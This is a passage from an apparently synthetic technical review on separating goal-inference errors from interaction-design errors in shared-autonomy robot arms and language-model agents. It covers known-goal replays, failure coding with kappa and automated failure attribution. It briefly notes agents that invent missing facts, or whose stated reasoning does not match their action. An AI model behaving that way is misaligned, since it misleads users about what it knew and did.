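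This learning changes the value of each correct guess. At 50% accuracy, people used the toolbar for about 35% of their selections (50% × 70.6%), and at 70% accuracy for about 60% (70% × 86.4%). If they had still used only 70.6% of the correct suggestions, the second figure would have been 49%. An experimenter therefore cannot measure g and l at one error rate and assume they stay the same at another.

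The 16% threshold for the robot arm relies on that assumption. After seeing the robot make mistakes, users said they did not trust the aggressive setting and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. A robot that was wrong in only 10% of trials might save more time when right, because users would let it work. Each error might also waste more time, because users would be slower to notice it. Some users in the experiment followed the aggressive robot's motion without realizing they were no longer in control.

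The robot's confidence was also unrealistic because it depended only on distance. The user's target was always the farther object, so the formula tended to give too much confidence to wrong guesses and too little to right ones. Suppose the bottle is 20 cm away, the box is 60 cm away and D is 80 cm. A robot that wrongly chooses the bottle has a confidence of 0.75, while one that has been told the user wants the box has only 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, an aggressive robot would take over immediately when it was wrong and hold back when it was right. The incomplete object list in the VOSA study also led to confident errors. Dragan suggests using the estimated probability of the goal instead of distance, or including how well the user's movements fit the predicted goal. Either change could make aggressive help less harmful without making the guesses more accurate.

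A fixed script also prevents users from improving the guesses. In a separate experiment, Dragan and colleagues trained four people to exaggerate their movements to the left or right so that a working predictor could identify the target sooner. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the predictor's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with HERB. With four other people and a simulated robot built like a human arm, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Other systems let users change the guess directly. In *Fast Explicit-Input Assistance for Teleoperation in Clutter* (2024), the user points the gripper at an object or a surface, and the system rapidly updates its suggested grasp or placement. A wrong suggestion in that system may last only a moment, but a script could keep it in place for the whole trial.

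The assistance also affects the evidence used for inference. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, warn that an aggressive robot with the wrong target corrupts the data it learns from, because the user's movements then include attempts to fight it. The action rule can therefore cause later inference errors, which a script would hide by supplying the next guess regardless of what the user did. To keep this effect, an experimenter could script only the first guess and let a working inference system make the later ones.

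## What happens when the same guess is acted on in different ways?

When the assistant's guesses are scripted, the experimenter can choose how often they are right. In a fixed-inference comparison, the experimenter doesn't have that control, because both designs use the same working inference system. The errors are ones that a real system makes, and they can disappear as the user keeps steering.

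### Helping towards one goal or several

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, compared two systems for a joystick-driven robot arm. Both used the same algorithm to estimate the goal, which favours the objects that the user's joystick movements would reach efficiently. The single-goal system, the blending method that Dragan and Srinivasa tested with HERB, helps only towards the most probable object. The all-goals system looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

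expected cost of a movement = sum over all goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the movement

Suppose the cost is the number of seconds left until the gripper reaches the object the user wants. The table compares three movements, first when the probability that the user wants the box is 0.6 and then when it is 0.9.

| Movement | Cost if the user wants the box | Cost if the user wants the bottle | Expected cost, box at 0.6 | Expected cost, box at 0.9 |
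|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the box | 8 | 16 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Straight to the bottle | 16 | 8 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Forward, between them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the probability of the box is 0.6, the robot moves forward, which helps whichever object the user wants. It turns towards the box once that probability passes 0.75. A robot that considers only the most probable goal would have to head for the box at once or wait until it was surer. If the gripper is already directly between the two objects, no movement helps with both. The all-goals system then behaves much like blending, giving more help as one goal becomes more probable.

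The formula assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next moment, which keeps the calculation fast. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants. In the experiment, the formula also included a penalty for departing from the user's command.

Ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. They were significantly faster with the all-goals system and moved the joysticks less. But their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (single-goal system) to 7 (all-goals system). This was not significantly different from the neutral rating of 4, although with only ten people the test could easily have missed a real preference.

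The users knew that the all-goals system was faster, but they felt more in control with the single-goal system. One disliked the feeling that the faster system had "a mind of its own". *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* reports a similar result from 24 participants, who felt less in control of the arm when the robot had more of the control.

Since both systems used the same predictor, a difference in prediction method cannot explain these results. But their action rules differed in both how many goals they considered and when they started helping. The single-goal system set its level of help with the distance formula from the HERB study, so it did nothing until the gripper was fairly close to an object, while the all-goals system helped from the start. Either difference could explain the time saved. A third system that moved towards the most probable object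 from the start would help separate the two.

### Replaying a trial with the true goal

Javdani and colleagues also plotted one trial from each of two users, showing the joystick input and the robot's contribution to the motion. They then used the recordings to calculate what the robot would have contributed at each moment if it had known the goal, which provides a known-goal condition without running another trial.

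One of these users preferred the all-goals system and let it do most of the task. This user never steered along one of the three axes, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects in that direction. The other preferred the single-goal system and sometimes pushed against the all-goals robot. Along one axis, this user's input also opposed what the robot would have done if it had known the true goal.

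Perfect inference would not have removed that disagreement, which suggests that the action rule caused it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the cost function did not make the robot perform the task as the user wanted. For example, a user might want to line up with the cup before approaching it, while the robot takes the shortest path. Even so, this user was faster with the all-goals system.

One user's plot can show that such a conflict occurs, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the two plots to illustrate contrasting strategies and did not report how often the other eight users opposed the robot. The recording also shows only how this user responded to this arm, and the user might not have pushed back against one that had the correct goal from the start. A user who has learned to distrust the arm may resist it even when it is moving the right way.

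Repeating the calculation for all 30 trials with the all-goals system would be more informative. If users opposed the actual robot 20% of the time and the known-goal version 15% of the time, inference errors would seem to account for only a quarter of the conflict.

### When the hardest part comes first

The preference changed in a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a robot arm made for people with disabilities. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so users pressed a button to switch between moving and turning the fork. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each person tried the single-goal system, the all-goals system, unaided control and a fully autonomous robot that chose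 a bite itself.

The all-goals system was faster than the single-goal system and succeeded more often. This time users also liked it significantly more and ranked it higher, although they still felt less in control. The single-goal system was not significantly faster than unaided control.

The single-goal system gave no help for 69% of the time. On average it took 29.4 seconds to begin helping, while an entire trial with the all-goals system took 18.5 seconds. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which users normally did first. Every bite required this turn, so the all-goals system could help with it before it had inferred which bite the user wanted.

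Javdani and colleagues attribute the delay to a predictor that could not become confident. But their measure of confidence was again the distance to the nearest target, not the estimated probability of a goal, so the delay came at least partly from the action rule. A team that tested only the single-goal system might have tried to build a better predictor, although the comparison shows that the existing one was good enough for a different action rule.

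The all-goals system also had a fault. When the camera slightly misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. This could happen even when the robot had the right bite as its goal. The original error was in perception, but the action rule made it harder to overcome.

In another experiment, HERB stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The all-goals robot kept updating its estimate of which box the person would choose next. The comparison robot waited until it was 50% confident in one choice, then picked a different box for itself. In the data from 26 people, the whole task took longer with the all-goals robot (65.9 seconds against 60.6). Its hand never came within 8 cm of the person's hand, while the comparison robot's hand was that close 0.44% of the time. These differences can't be attributed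 to the action rule alone, because the comparison robot also used a different motion planner and stopped inferring once it had committed to a box.

### Two action rules and one frozen estimate

Researchers can make the guesses identical by stopping the inference before the assistant acts. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. In a grid world of locked doors, coloured keys and gems, the assistant watched the user move and then received an instruction, such as a request for a red key. It calculated the probability that the user wanted each gem, and these probabilities then stayed fixed.

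The researchers compared two ways of acting on the goals' probabilities. The weighted-cost rule considers all the goals, like the all-goals robot. The sampling rule draws one goal at random according to the probabilities and follows a plan for it, whereas the single-goal robot always chooses the most probable goal.

They also varied the evidence behind the estimate. The table shows the results for 30 grid-world problems. Precision is the share of the keys and doors the assistant chose that were correct.

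| Evidence | Probability given to the true goal | Precision, weighted cost | Precision, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instruction | 0.74 | 97% | 91% |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 90% | 79% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 72% |

With both kinds of evidence, the weighted-cost rule was more precise than the sampling rule, which took 9% more steps. The differences were larger in a set of 25 household problems, where precision was 87% with the weighted-cost rule and 59% with sampling, and sampling produced plans that were 22% longer.

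In one grid-world problem, the user asks for a red door to be opened, but there are two. The user's goal is more likely to be the blue gem than the green one. The first door leads to both gems. The second is the most efficient choice for the blue gem but makes the green one unreachable. The weighted-cost rule opens the first door, while the sampling rule opens the second 66% of the time.

In the last row of the table, where the assistant had only the user's actions as evidence, its estimates were poor and sampling was more precise than the weighted-cost rule. But sampling found about the same share of the keys and doors the user needed (41% against 40%). The better action rule can therefore depend on the quality of the inference, though sampling was more precise in only one of the two settings. In the household problems, the weighted-cost rule was more precise with every kind of evidence.

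Even with both kinds of evidence, the estimate was wrong in one grid-world problem because the user had not taken an efficient route to the true goal. The assistant using the weighted-cost rule carried out the wrong actions. The one using the sampling rule sometimes helped because it could draw a goal with a lower estimated probability. Both assistants had the same inference error, but the action rule determined how often it led to failure. This is only one case, so it doesn't show that sampling is generally safer when the estimate is wrong.

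Freezing the estimate ensures that the assistants being compared act on the same guess, but it also prevents them from correcting that guess. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the weighted-cost assistant keep watching the user, its precision with actions alone rose from 43% to 88%. Much of the harm in the frozen condition would therefore not last in a system that kept updating its estimate.

### Changing what the joystick does

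*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) used a two-by-two design, but its factors differ from those used to separate inference from interaction design. Ten people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that had either an ordinary or a learned mapping, both with and without shared autonomy. Under the learned mapping, the joystick first moves the arm towards a plate. Once the robot is confident about which plate the person wants, the same movements adjust how the fork cuts, stabs or scoops.

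People completed two eating tasks fastest with the learned mapping and shared autonomy together. One task was to stab a marshmallow, scoop it through icing and dip it in rice. People kept the fork in a stabbing position throughout when they used the ordinary mapping with shared autonomy, but turned it to scoop when they used the learned mapping. The mapping therefore affected what they could do after reaching the right plate.

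The design cannot measure an inference gap, because turning off shared autonomy removes both the guess and the help. Its "goal error" measure cannot detect a wrong guess either, because it is the distance to the nearest plate, and an arm over the wrong plate scores as well as one over the right plate. Shared autonomy significantly reduced this error under both mappings, so the arm stayed closer to a plate, but not necessarily the one the user wanted.

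The mapping also changes the evidence the robot uses to infer the person's goal. In Jeon and colleagues' method, the robot updates its estimate from the arm movement that the joystick input produces, not from the input itself. The robot can therefore infer a different goal from the same push under each mapping, even with the same inference formula.

### Showing or hiding the guess

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested the effect of changing only the display, with the action rule held fixed, in an online game. The player walks to one of four numbered stations, and a software agent has to infer which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the player moves away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four. It treats a station as the goal once that station's probability passes 0.95. If only two stations remain plausible,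 at 0.5 each, one step away from the second lowers its probability to about 0.048 and raises the first's to about 0.952, so the agent sets off.

One group never saw which stations the agent considered possible, another always saw this, and a third could press a button to see it. The researchers recruited 313 people and analysed data from 279. The groups took almost the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and almost the same time (p = 0.928), and their workload ratings did not differ significantly.

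Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on performance. Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), so the conclusion depends on written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one researcher checked. In the group without the display, 36% described confusion about the agent's behaviour. In the group that always saw the guess, 49% described deliberately trying to influence the agent.

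The display may have had little room to improve play in this game. Players knew that their score depended on how quickly the agent joined them, so many tried to signal their goal early even without the display. They could also watch the agent's movements, and they had three tries at each scenario.

A display did help when people worked with a real robot arm. Belsare and colleagues had 25 people shelve groceries and sort recycling, using the frames and spoken messages described earlier. Feedback brought the robot's guess closer to the user's true goal and reduced the number of corrections. For the shelving task, 52% preferred the frames with confidence scores. For the more cluttered sorting task, 48% preferred the single frame and only 16% the frames with scores. Showing all the probabilities did not consistently improve trust or the match between the robot's guess and the user's goal.

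The augmented-reality display in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* had a similar effect on acceptance. In an experiment with several kinds of assistive controller, users found the system more predictable and were more willing to hand over control when they had the display.

### The same algorithm can make different inferences

The result with the frames shows the main limit of fixed-inference comparisons. The inference algorithm stayed the same, but its guesses matched users' goals better when the frames were displayed. People who can see a frame around the wrong object can correct the robot sooner, and their corrections give the algorithm new evidence. In the shelving task, some people may instead have switched to an object the robot had already chosen, which would also improve the match. Such switching is less likely in the sorting task because its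 order was fixed.

An action rule can also change the evidence. In the example of the box and the bottle, a user might push right twice if they have to keep steering, but only once if they can relax. The same formula would then give the box a probability of 0.90 after two pushes and 0.75 after one.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately encourage users to relax. Their robot favors movements that would be likely if the user wanted the inferred object and unlikely if the user wanted any other, so it may take a slightly longer path to make its guess obvious. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's estimate better and put in less effort. When users let go of the joystick, the robot takes full control and receives little new evidence about their goal.

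In the 2015 comparison, Javdani and colleagues guarded against one form of this problem by updating the estimate only from the user's joystick input. Counting the arm's own movement as evidence would have reinforced whatever estimate the robot was already acting on. But their model assumed that users ignored the assistance, and the user who stopped steering along one axis clearly did not. They acknowledge this assumption and propose to relax it in later work.

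A hypothetical comparison shows how much this can matter. Suppose users keep steering with design A, so the robot guesses right in 80% of trials, but steer less with design B, so it guesses right in 65%. When the guess is right, 80% of trials succeed with A and 90% with B. When it is wrong, 10% succeed with A and 40% with B.

A: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 10% = 66%

B: 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 40% = 72.5%

B with A's accuracy: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 40% = 80%

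The experiment would show B ahead by 6.5 points. With equally accurate guesses, B would be ahead by 14, so the poorer evidence reduces its lead by 7.5 points. The 6.5-point lead is the relevant one for a team choosing between the two designs as they are. The 14-point lead measures how much better B handles guesses of the same quality, and calculating it requires knowing how accurate the guesses were under each design.

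Few of these studies provide that information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the probability of the true goal, which they froze so that it is the same for both action rules. Belsare and colleagues recorded the predicted goal throughout every trial and compared it with the true goal under each display. Neither article by Javdani and colleagues reports accuracy for each system. The researchers could have measured it in the feeding study, because users named their chosen bite aloud before steering. They instead asked users whether the robot had perceived their goals accurately, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Jeon and colleagues plotted the robot's confidence in the true goal for simulated users but not for their ten participants. Amitai and colleagues report no inference accuracy.

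*HARMONIC* (2018), a dataset of people operating a robot arm, offers a useful design for future comparisons. It used one method of goal inference with four strengths of assistance. At the lowest strength, the system calculated its help but discarded it, leaving the user in full control. At the highest, the robot moved by itself and used the joystick input only as evidence of the user's goal. If researchers also record the true goal, they can compare the accuracy of the guesses at each strength and measure how much the assistance changes the evidence people provide.

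## Can failures be sorted by cause after the fact?

For known-goal conditions and fixed-inference comparisons, researchers have to build a second version of the assistant before the experiment. Failure coding needs only records of what went wrong, so researchers can also apply it to assistants already in use. They collect the failures, then list and define the possible causes. Two or more readers independently assign causes to the same failures, and the researchers measure how much the readers agree. If agreement is low, the researchers usually sharpen the definitions and have the readers code a new batch of failures.

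### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers code 100 failures of the robot arm as either inference errors or interaction-design errors.

| | Reader 2: inference | Reader 2: design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: inference | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Reader 1: design | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The readers agree on 54 + 24 = 78 failures, but they would agree on many even if they guessed. If each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as in the table, both would choose inference 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time and both would choose design 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, so they would agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

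κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to develop MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of language-model agents fail. The list covers system design, misalignment between agents and poor checking of results. Human experts coded runs independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until kappa reached 0.88. A language model given the definitions and some worked examples then agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions (kappa 0.77). Without the examples, it agreed on 89% (kappa 0.58). Both pairs of figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs, so two coders who usually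 answer "absent" will usually agree.

Coders may agree on where a run went wrong but not on why. Luan and colleagues had three people code the 536 failed web tasks that they later reran. All three chose the same point of failure in 73.9% of cases, but the same combination of causes in only 52.2%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several coders after correcting for chance, was 0.574 for the causes. It was lowest, at 0.374, for the category of repeated or stalled progress, and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for what belonged in that category.

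Communication can be just as hard to judge. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had grounded their work in shared facts, for example by confirming a number before relying on it. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.398. An assistant that fails to confirm something with its user may be making an interaction-design error, so low agreement on such questions makes those errors hard to count.

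Two readers can agree closely and still assign the wrong codes. If both assume that a sudden movement means a wrong guess, they will give the arm that lurches at the box the same incorrect code.

### Comparing a written goal with the true one

Readers have less to guess when the assistant writes down the goal it has inferred. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on household tasks in simulated buildings. A language model turns the user's instruction into explicit conditions, and a separate planning program looks for actions that satisfy them. If the user wants all the closed doors opened except the one to the home office, the conditions should require every other door to be open at the end and the office door to stay closed throughout.

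OntoPlan failed 17 of 150 tasks. For each failure, Nam and colleagues compared the conditions the system had written with the benchmark's hidden conditions. In 13 cases, the system had picked the wrong object or place, such as the wrong one of two dining tables, or a bedroom when the user had said "the study". In two cases it left out part of the goal, in one it dropped an instruction to avoid a corridor, and in one it produced no valid goal. The system returned a plan for the other 149 tasks, and every plan could run to the end. The researchers therefore trace the failures to interpretation rather than planning.

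This is strong evidence because the planning program acts on the written conditions. If the conditions contain the wrong table, the robot goes there, and anyone can check the table's name against the benchmark.

However, the test could hardly have detected an interaction-design error, because no user was present to be interrupted or startled and the score depended only on what happened to the objects and rooms. Whenever the system tried to ask a question, an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Some of the 13 wrong choices might have been avoided if the system had been able to ask a person. On a separate set of 10 deliberately ambiguous instructions, OntoPlan reached the goal in one case with the automatic reply and in eight when a person answered. The code "wrong object" correctly describes the estimate, but it does not show whether a different action rule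 would have prevented the failure.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, points out that several of MAST's failure types can occur only if agents communicate. An assistant that never asks questions cannot ask badly worded ones, so when systems are compared, a low count of communication failures may mean only that the assistant had no opportunity to make them.

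### Judging from behaviour alone

Many assistants leave no separate record of the goal, so coders have to infer the cause from the output. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested 12 models on 4,209 planning problems. A judge model compared each plan with a reference solution and could give it any of six labels:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping too early or leaving out part of the task
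- violating a constraint
- faulty logic
- misusing a tool
- inventing facts

When the models had to write a complete plan before acting, misunderstood goals were rare, occurring in 0.3% of GPT-5's plans and 7.8% of those by the weakest model, InternVL3.5-30B. Constraint violations were far more common, at 16.4% for GPT-5 and up to 50.0% for other models.

These figures seem to show that models nearly always correctly infer what the user wants, but they depend on how the error categories are defined. OntoPlan's failure to avoid the corridor counted as an error of interpretation. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, a plan that went through a forbidden corridor would naturally count as a constraint violation, although staying out of the corridor was part of what the user wanted. If every constraint violation were an inference error, GPT-5's rate could be as high as 16.7% instead of 0.3%. The true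 rate must lie between the two, because a model can write the same plan whether it misinterprets a constraint or interprets it correctly and then fails to follow it.

A plan can also have several errors. GPT-5's six error rates add up to 32.0%, although only 25.5% of its plans were incorrect. Unless the judge also found errors in correct plans, some plans must have had more than one type of error. The rates show how common each type was, but not which one made a plan fail.

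The categories are still useful for repairs. In another test, a critic reviewed each plan and the model then revised it. For the largest InternVL model, the share of correct plans rose from 22.0% to 42.7% with an ordinary critic and to 60.0% with a critic that used the six categories. The categories evidently helped the models find faults, even if some labels were wrong.

Cemri and colleagues point out that different causes can produce the same behaviour. An agent may lack a fact it needs because another agent withheld it, because it ignored the fact, or because the system lost part of the conversation. Two of the five failure modes in AppWorld-UL can also look the same. An agent may attach the wrong note to an email because it never noticed a gap in the request, or because it noticed the gap but invented the missing fact.

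### What users can report

Users know what they wanted, so their accounts can fill some of these gaps. Fu and colleagues had 12 people do tabletop tasks with a joystick-driven robot arm, both unaided and with three assistants. Users told one assistant, SAPS, the goal aloud, and it used a pretrained model to choose its movements. The other two, CASPER and the researchers' own system, had to infer the goal. Users said afterwards that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

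SAPS appears to have made interaction-design errors and CASPER inference errors, and other evidence partly supports this. SAPS had been told the goal, so a wrong guess is unlikely to explain its resistance. CASPER's recorded predictions were less accurate than those of the researchers' own system, and users often had to override CASPER until it predicted correctly.

Neither complaint establishes the cause, though. SAPS may have resisted because its model was bad at the movements, which would be a failure of skill. The researchers had trained it on only 10 extra demonstrations for each familiar task. CASPER's wrong predictions were disruptive partly because it automates a whole skill once it has inferred an intention. Fu and colleagues' system begins to help when its confidence in a goal passes 0.8, and even then contributes only 10% of the motion. Under that rule, the same wrong prediction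 would have been much easier to override. The users' phrase "interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" covers both the prediction and how the robot acted on it.

In the questionnaires, users rated the researchers' system as better at inferring their goals than every alternative, including SAPS, which had been told the goal. They seem to have taken unhelpful movement as a sign that the robot had not understood them. Users can reliably report that they had to fight the arm, but their explanation of why it resisted should be checked against the robot's goal estimate.

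### How well models find the cause

A failed run can be long, so researchers have tried to automate the coding of failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random choice.

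When one agent interprets the request and another carries it out, naming the agent responsible for a failure comes close to separating inference errors from later ones. But an accuracy of 53.5% in naming the agent is too low for that purpose. Naming the step where the failure occurred does not identify the type of error either, because a single step can contain both a wrong guess and a clumsy action.

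Newer methods do better, but their scores are hard to compare because the data and instructions differ. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate. Its own small model, trained on failures that the researchers had created or checked by replay, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When. In *ReCast* (2026), three more recent models that judged runs step by step found the root cause in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.2% to 50.0% of runs across repeated tests.

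Some of this accuracy may require no understanding of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares published methods with rules that use only a step's position. On one part of Who&When, always choosing the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while the published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6%. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always choosing the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. An automated coder's accuracy therefore means little unless it is higher than the accuracy of such rules.

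The reference labels are uncertain too. Who&When's annotators were unsure about some of their labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three judge models received the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure, and still disagreed about the causes.

*Who&When Pro* avoids much of this uncertainty by creating failures on purpose. The researchers replay the first part of a successful run exactly and then insert an error, so they know where the failure began. They made 12,326 failed runs this way. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to recognize than those that agents make on their own.

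Random coding errors also distort the totals. Suppose a coder classifies 80% of failures correctly, whether the cause was inference or interaction design. If inference errors cause 70% of one assistant's failures, the coder will on average report 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If they cause 40% of another assistant's failures, the coder will report 44%. The measured difference is then 18 points instead of 30, and coding more failures will not correct it.

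### The first error, the last error and the decisive one

When a trial contains several errors, the rule for choosing which one to record can determine how the failure is classified. Suppose the robot arm first drifts towards the bottle, the user pulls it back, and a few seconds later it correctly moves towards the box, but so abruptly that it knocks the box off the table. A coder who records the first visible error will classify this as an inference error, while one who records the last will classify it as an interaction-design error. If the arm would have moved too abruptly anyway, correcting its first guess would not have prevented the failure.

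*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) records the earliest stage at which an attempt to repair a program failed, so that later symptoms such as failed tests do not hide the original mistake. This makes sense when each stage depends on the one before, since an agent cannot fix a file it has not found. It works less well with a robot arm, because the user can undo an early mistake.

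Many failures may have no single decisive step. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When there is no decisive step, annotators almost always mark the point where the agent gave up, which explains why choosing the last step scores so well. But the last step is a poor guide to repairs, since a strong model's score fell by 17.1 points when Canale and Soulis forced it to intervene there in a failed run. They also note that an effective repair need not come at the earliest cause, so even a successful replay may not show where the failure began.

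Coders who know that a run failed are looking for a cause, so they may blame a step they would otherwise have accepted. Canale and Soulis offer indirect evidence of this. In their main test, a model reads a whole run and is told that it failed. In a second test, a model watches a run without knowing how it will end and may replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Knowing the outcome is only one possible reason for this gap, because the model in the second test also sees less of the run and can intervene only before irreversible actions such as refunds.

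A more direct test would give human coders a mix of successful and failed runs with the endings removed. If the coders found a wrong guess in 50% of the failures and 40% of the successes, wrong guesses would explain far fewer than half of the failures. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues ran their automated judges both with and without the correct answer to the task, and human coders could do the same.

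A language model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence of its goal than OntoPlan's written conditions, because OntoPlan's planning program works from those conditions, while a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its action. An agent may write that the user wants the red folder and then open the blue one. A reader can spot such mismatches, and MAST has a category for them. But even when the reasoning matches the action, the model may have written a plausible explanation for a choice it would have made anyway. Researchers can test for this by changing the stated goal and seeing whether the action changes too.

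### Checking a code by replay

Researchers can also test an individual code by replaying the failed run with and without the true goal, as described earlier. If the assistant succeeds in nine of ten runs with the true goal and one of ten without it, the code "inference error" is well supported. If it succeeds in only two of ten with the true goal and one of ten without it, the wrong guess is not enough to explain the failure.

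Coding a failure as an "interaction-design error" requires a different replay, in which the experimenter keeps the correct estimate and changes the action, for example by making the assistant ask before it deletes a file. Some failures will meet both tests, like the 15 trials at the table that either repair would have fixed, and these should get both codes.

When the correct alternative is unknown, an experimenter can draw new versions of one step from the same model and measure how much the results change, as Shah describes. This can show that the step mattered, but not whether the goal or the action was at fault, because a new version may change both.

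The corrected goal should not give the assistant any other help. If the experimenter replaces "attach the blue note" with "attach the red note, which is in the archive folder", the assistant is also told where to look. Canale and Soulis guard against a similar problem by deleting any free-text explanation from the replacement action, so that the diagnosing model cannot use it to pass the agent a plan.

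Nam and colleagues used a form of substitution to diagnose failures in DELTA, one of the systems they compared with OntoPlan. DELTA returned no plan for 84 of the 150 tasks. When DELTA wrote a well-formed but unsolvable problem, the researchers added the true facts about the scene, then any missing objects, and recorded which addition made the problem solvable. They attributed 18 of the 84 failures to missing facts about the starting state. The same approach would work for wrong goals. Replacing the wrong dining table with the right one in OntoPlan's conditions and rerunning the planner would test the code directly.

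Researchers can check the coding by replaying a sample of the failures. Suppose readers code 200 failures as inference errors, and the experimenter replays a random 40 of them, giving the assistant the true goal. If the true goal repairs 30 of the 40, after allowing for chance successes, then about 75% of the inference-error codes are right, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The experimenter should also replay some failures that the readers coded as interaction-design errors. If the true goal repairs many of those too, the readers have missed inference errors.

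## When can the two kinds of error not be separated?

An experimenter can test a failure by giving the assistant the true goal only if they know what that goal was. This is easy in a laboratory task, where the experimenter usually assigns the goal, the assistant's list of possible goals includes it, and the user keeps it to the end. In ordinary use, any of these conditions can fail, and it may then be unclear whether the assistant's estimate of the goal was right.

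### When the device records the wrong command

Some people who can't use a joystick control a wheelchair or robot arm by breathing through a tube. This sip-and-puff device distinguishes hard from soft sips and hard from soft puffs, which gives four commands. A user may intend a soft puff and produce a hard one, or may forget which breath does what. The robot then bases its inference on a command the user did not intend.

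Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, built a model of both slips:

P(action | recorded breath) ∝ P(action) × sum over intended breaths of P(recorded | intended) × P(intended | action)

The last factor covers users forgetting which breath produces an action, and the one before it covers users performing a breath incorrectly. To measure both, the researchers showed each user an action and asked which breath would produce it, then named a breath and asked the user to perform it.

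Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff switches it to another direction of movement. On a straight stretch of the route, the user wants to go forward with probability 0.9 and to switch with probability 0.1. The user remembers the commands perfectly, but 20% of intended soft puffs come out hard, as do 90% of intended hard puffs. If the device records a hard puff, the joint probabilities are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for going forward and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for switching. The user therefore probably wanted to go forward (0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 0.67), although the device recorded a command to switch.

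Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along set paths, with 120 trials in each of three conditions. When the system was sure enough that a command was unintended, it blocked the command in one condition, replaced it with the one it had inferred in another, and did nothing in the third. People finished fastest when the system replaced commands and slowest when it blocked them. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking was slow because it stopped people from reaching the right setting by a roundabout route. The robot had three directions of movement, so switching twice the wrong way led to the same setting as switching once the right way. People still rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no help.

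Blocking and correction used the same inference, so their difference in speed comes from the action rule. The slips are harder to classify. A misrecorded puff can lead to a wrong estimate of the goal, which makes the resulting failure an inference error, but designers choose the device and decide what each breath does. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues limited a joystick and a head-operated device to the commands that a sip-and-puff device allows, and people performed worse with both. Some of the bad evidence therefore comes from the interaction design.

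A known-goal condition would not separate the two kinds of error, because a slip both distorts the robot's inference about the goal and moves the robot. Giving the robot the true goal removes only the first effect, and the second would then look like an interaction-design error.

The best available remedy is to measure each user's slips beforehand, as this study did, and report them as a separate source of failure. This works well on a set path, where the correct next command is known. When the user can go anywhere, the right command depends on the user's goal, so an unexpected command could be a slip or a sign of a different goal.

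### When the goal is not on the list

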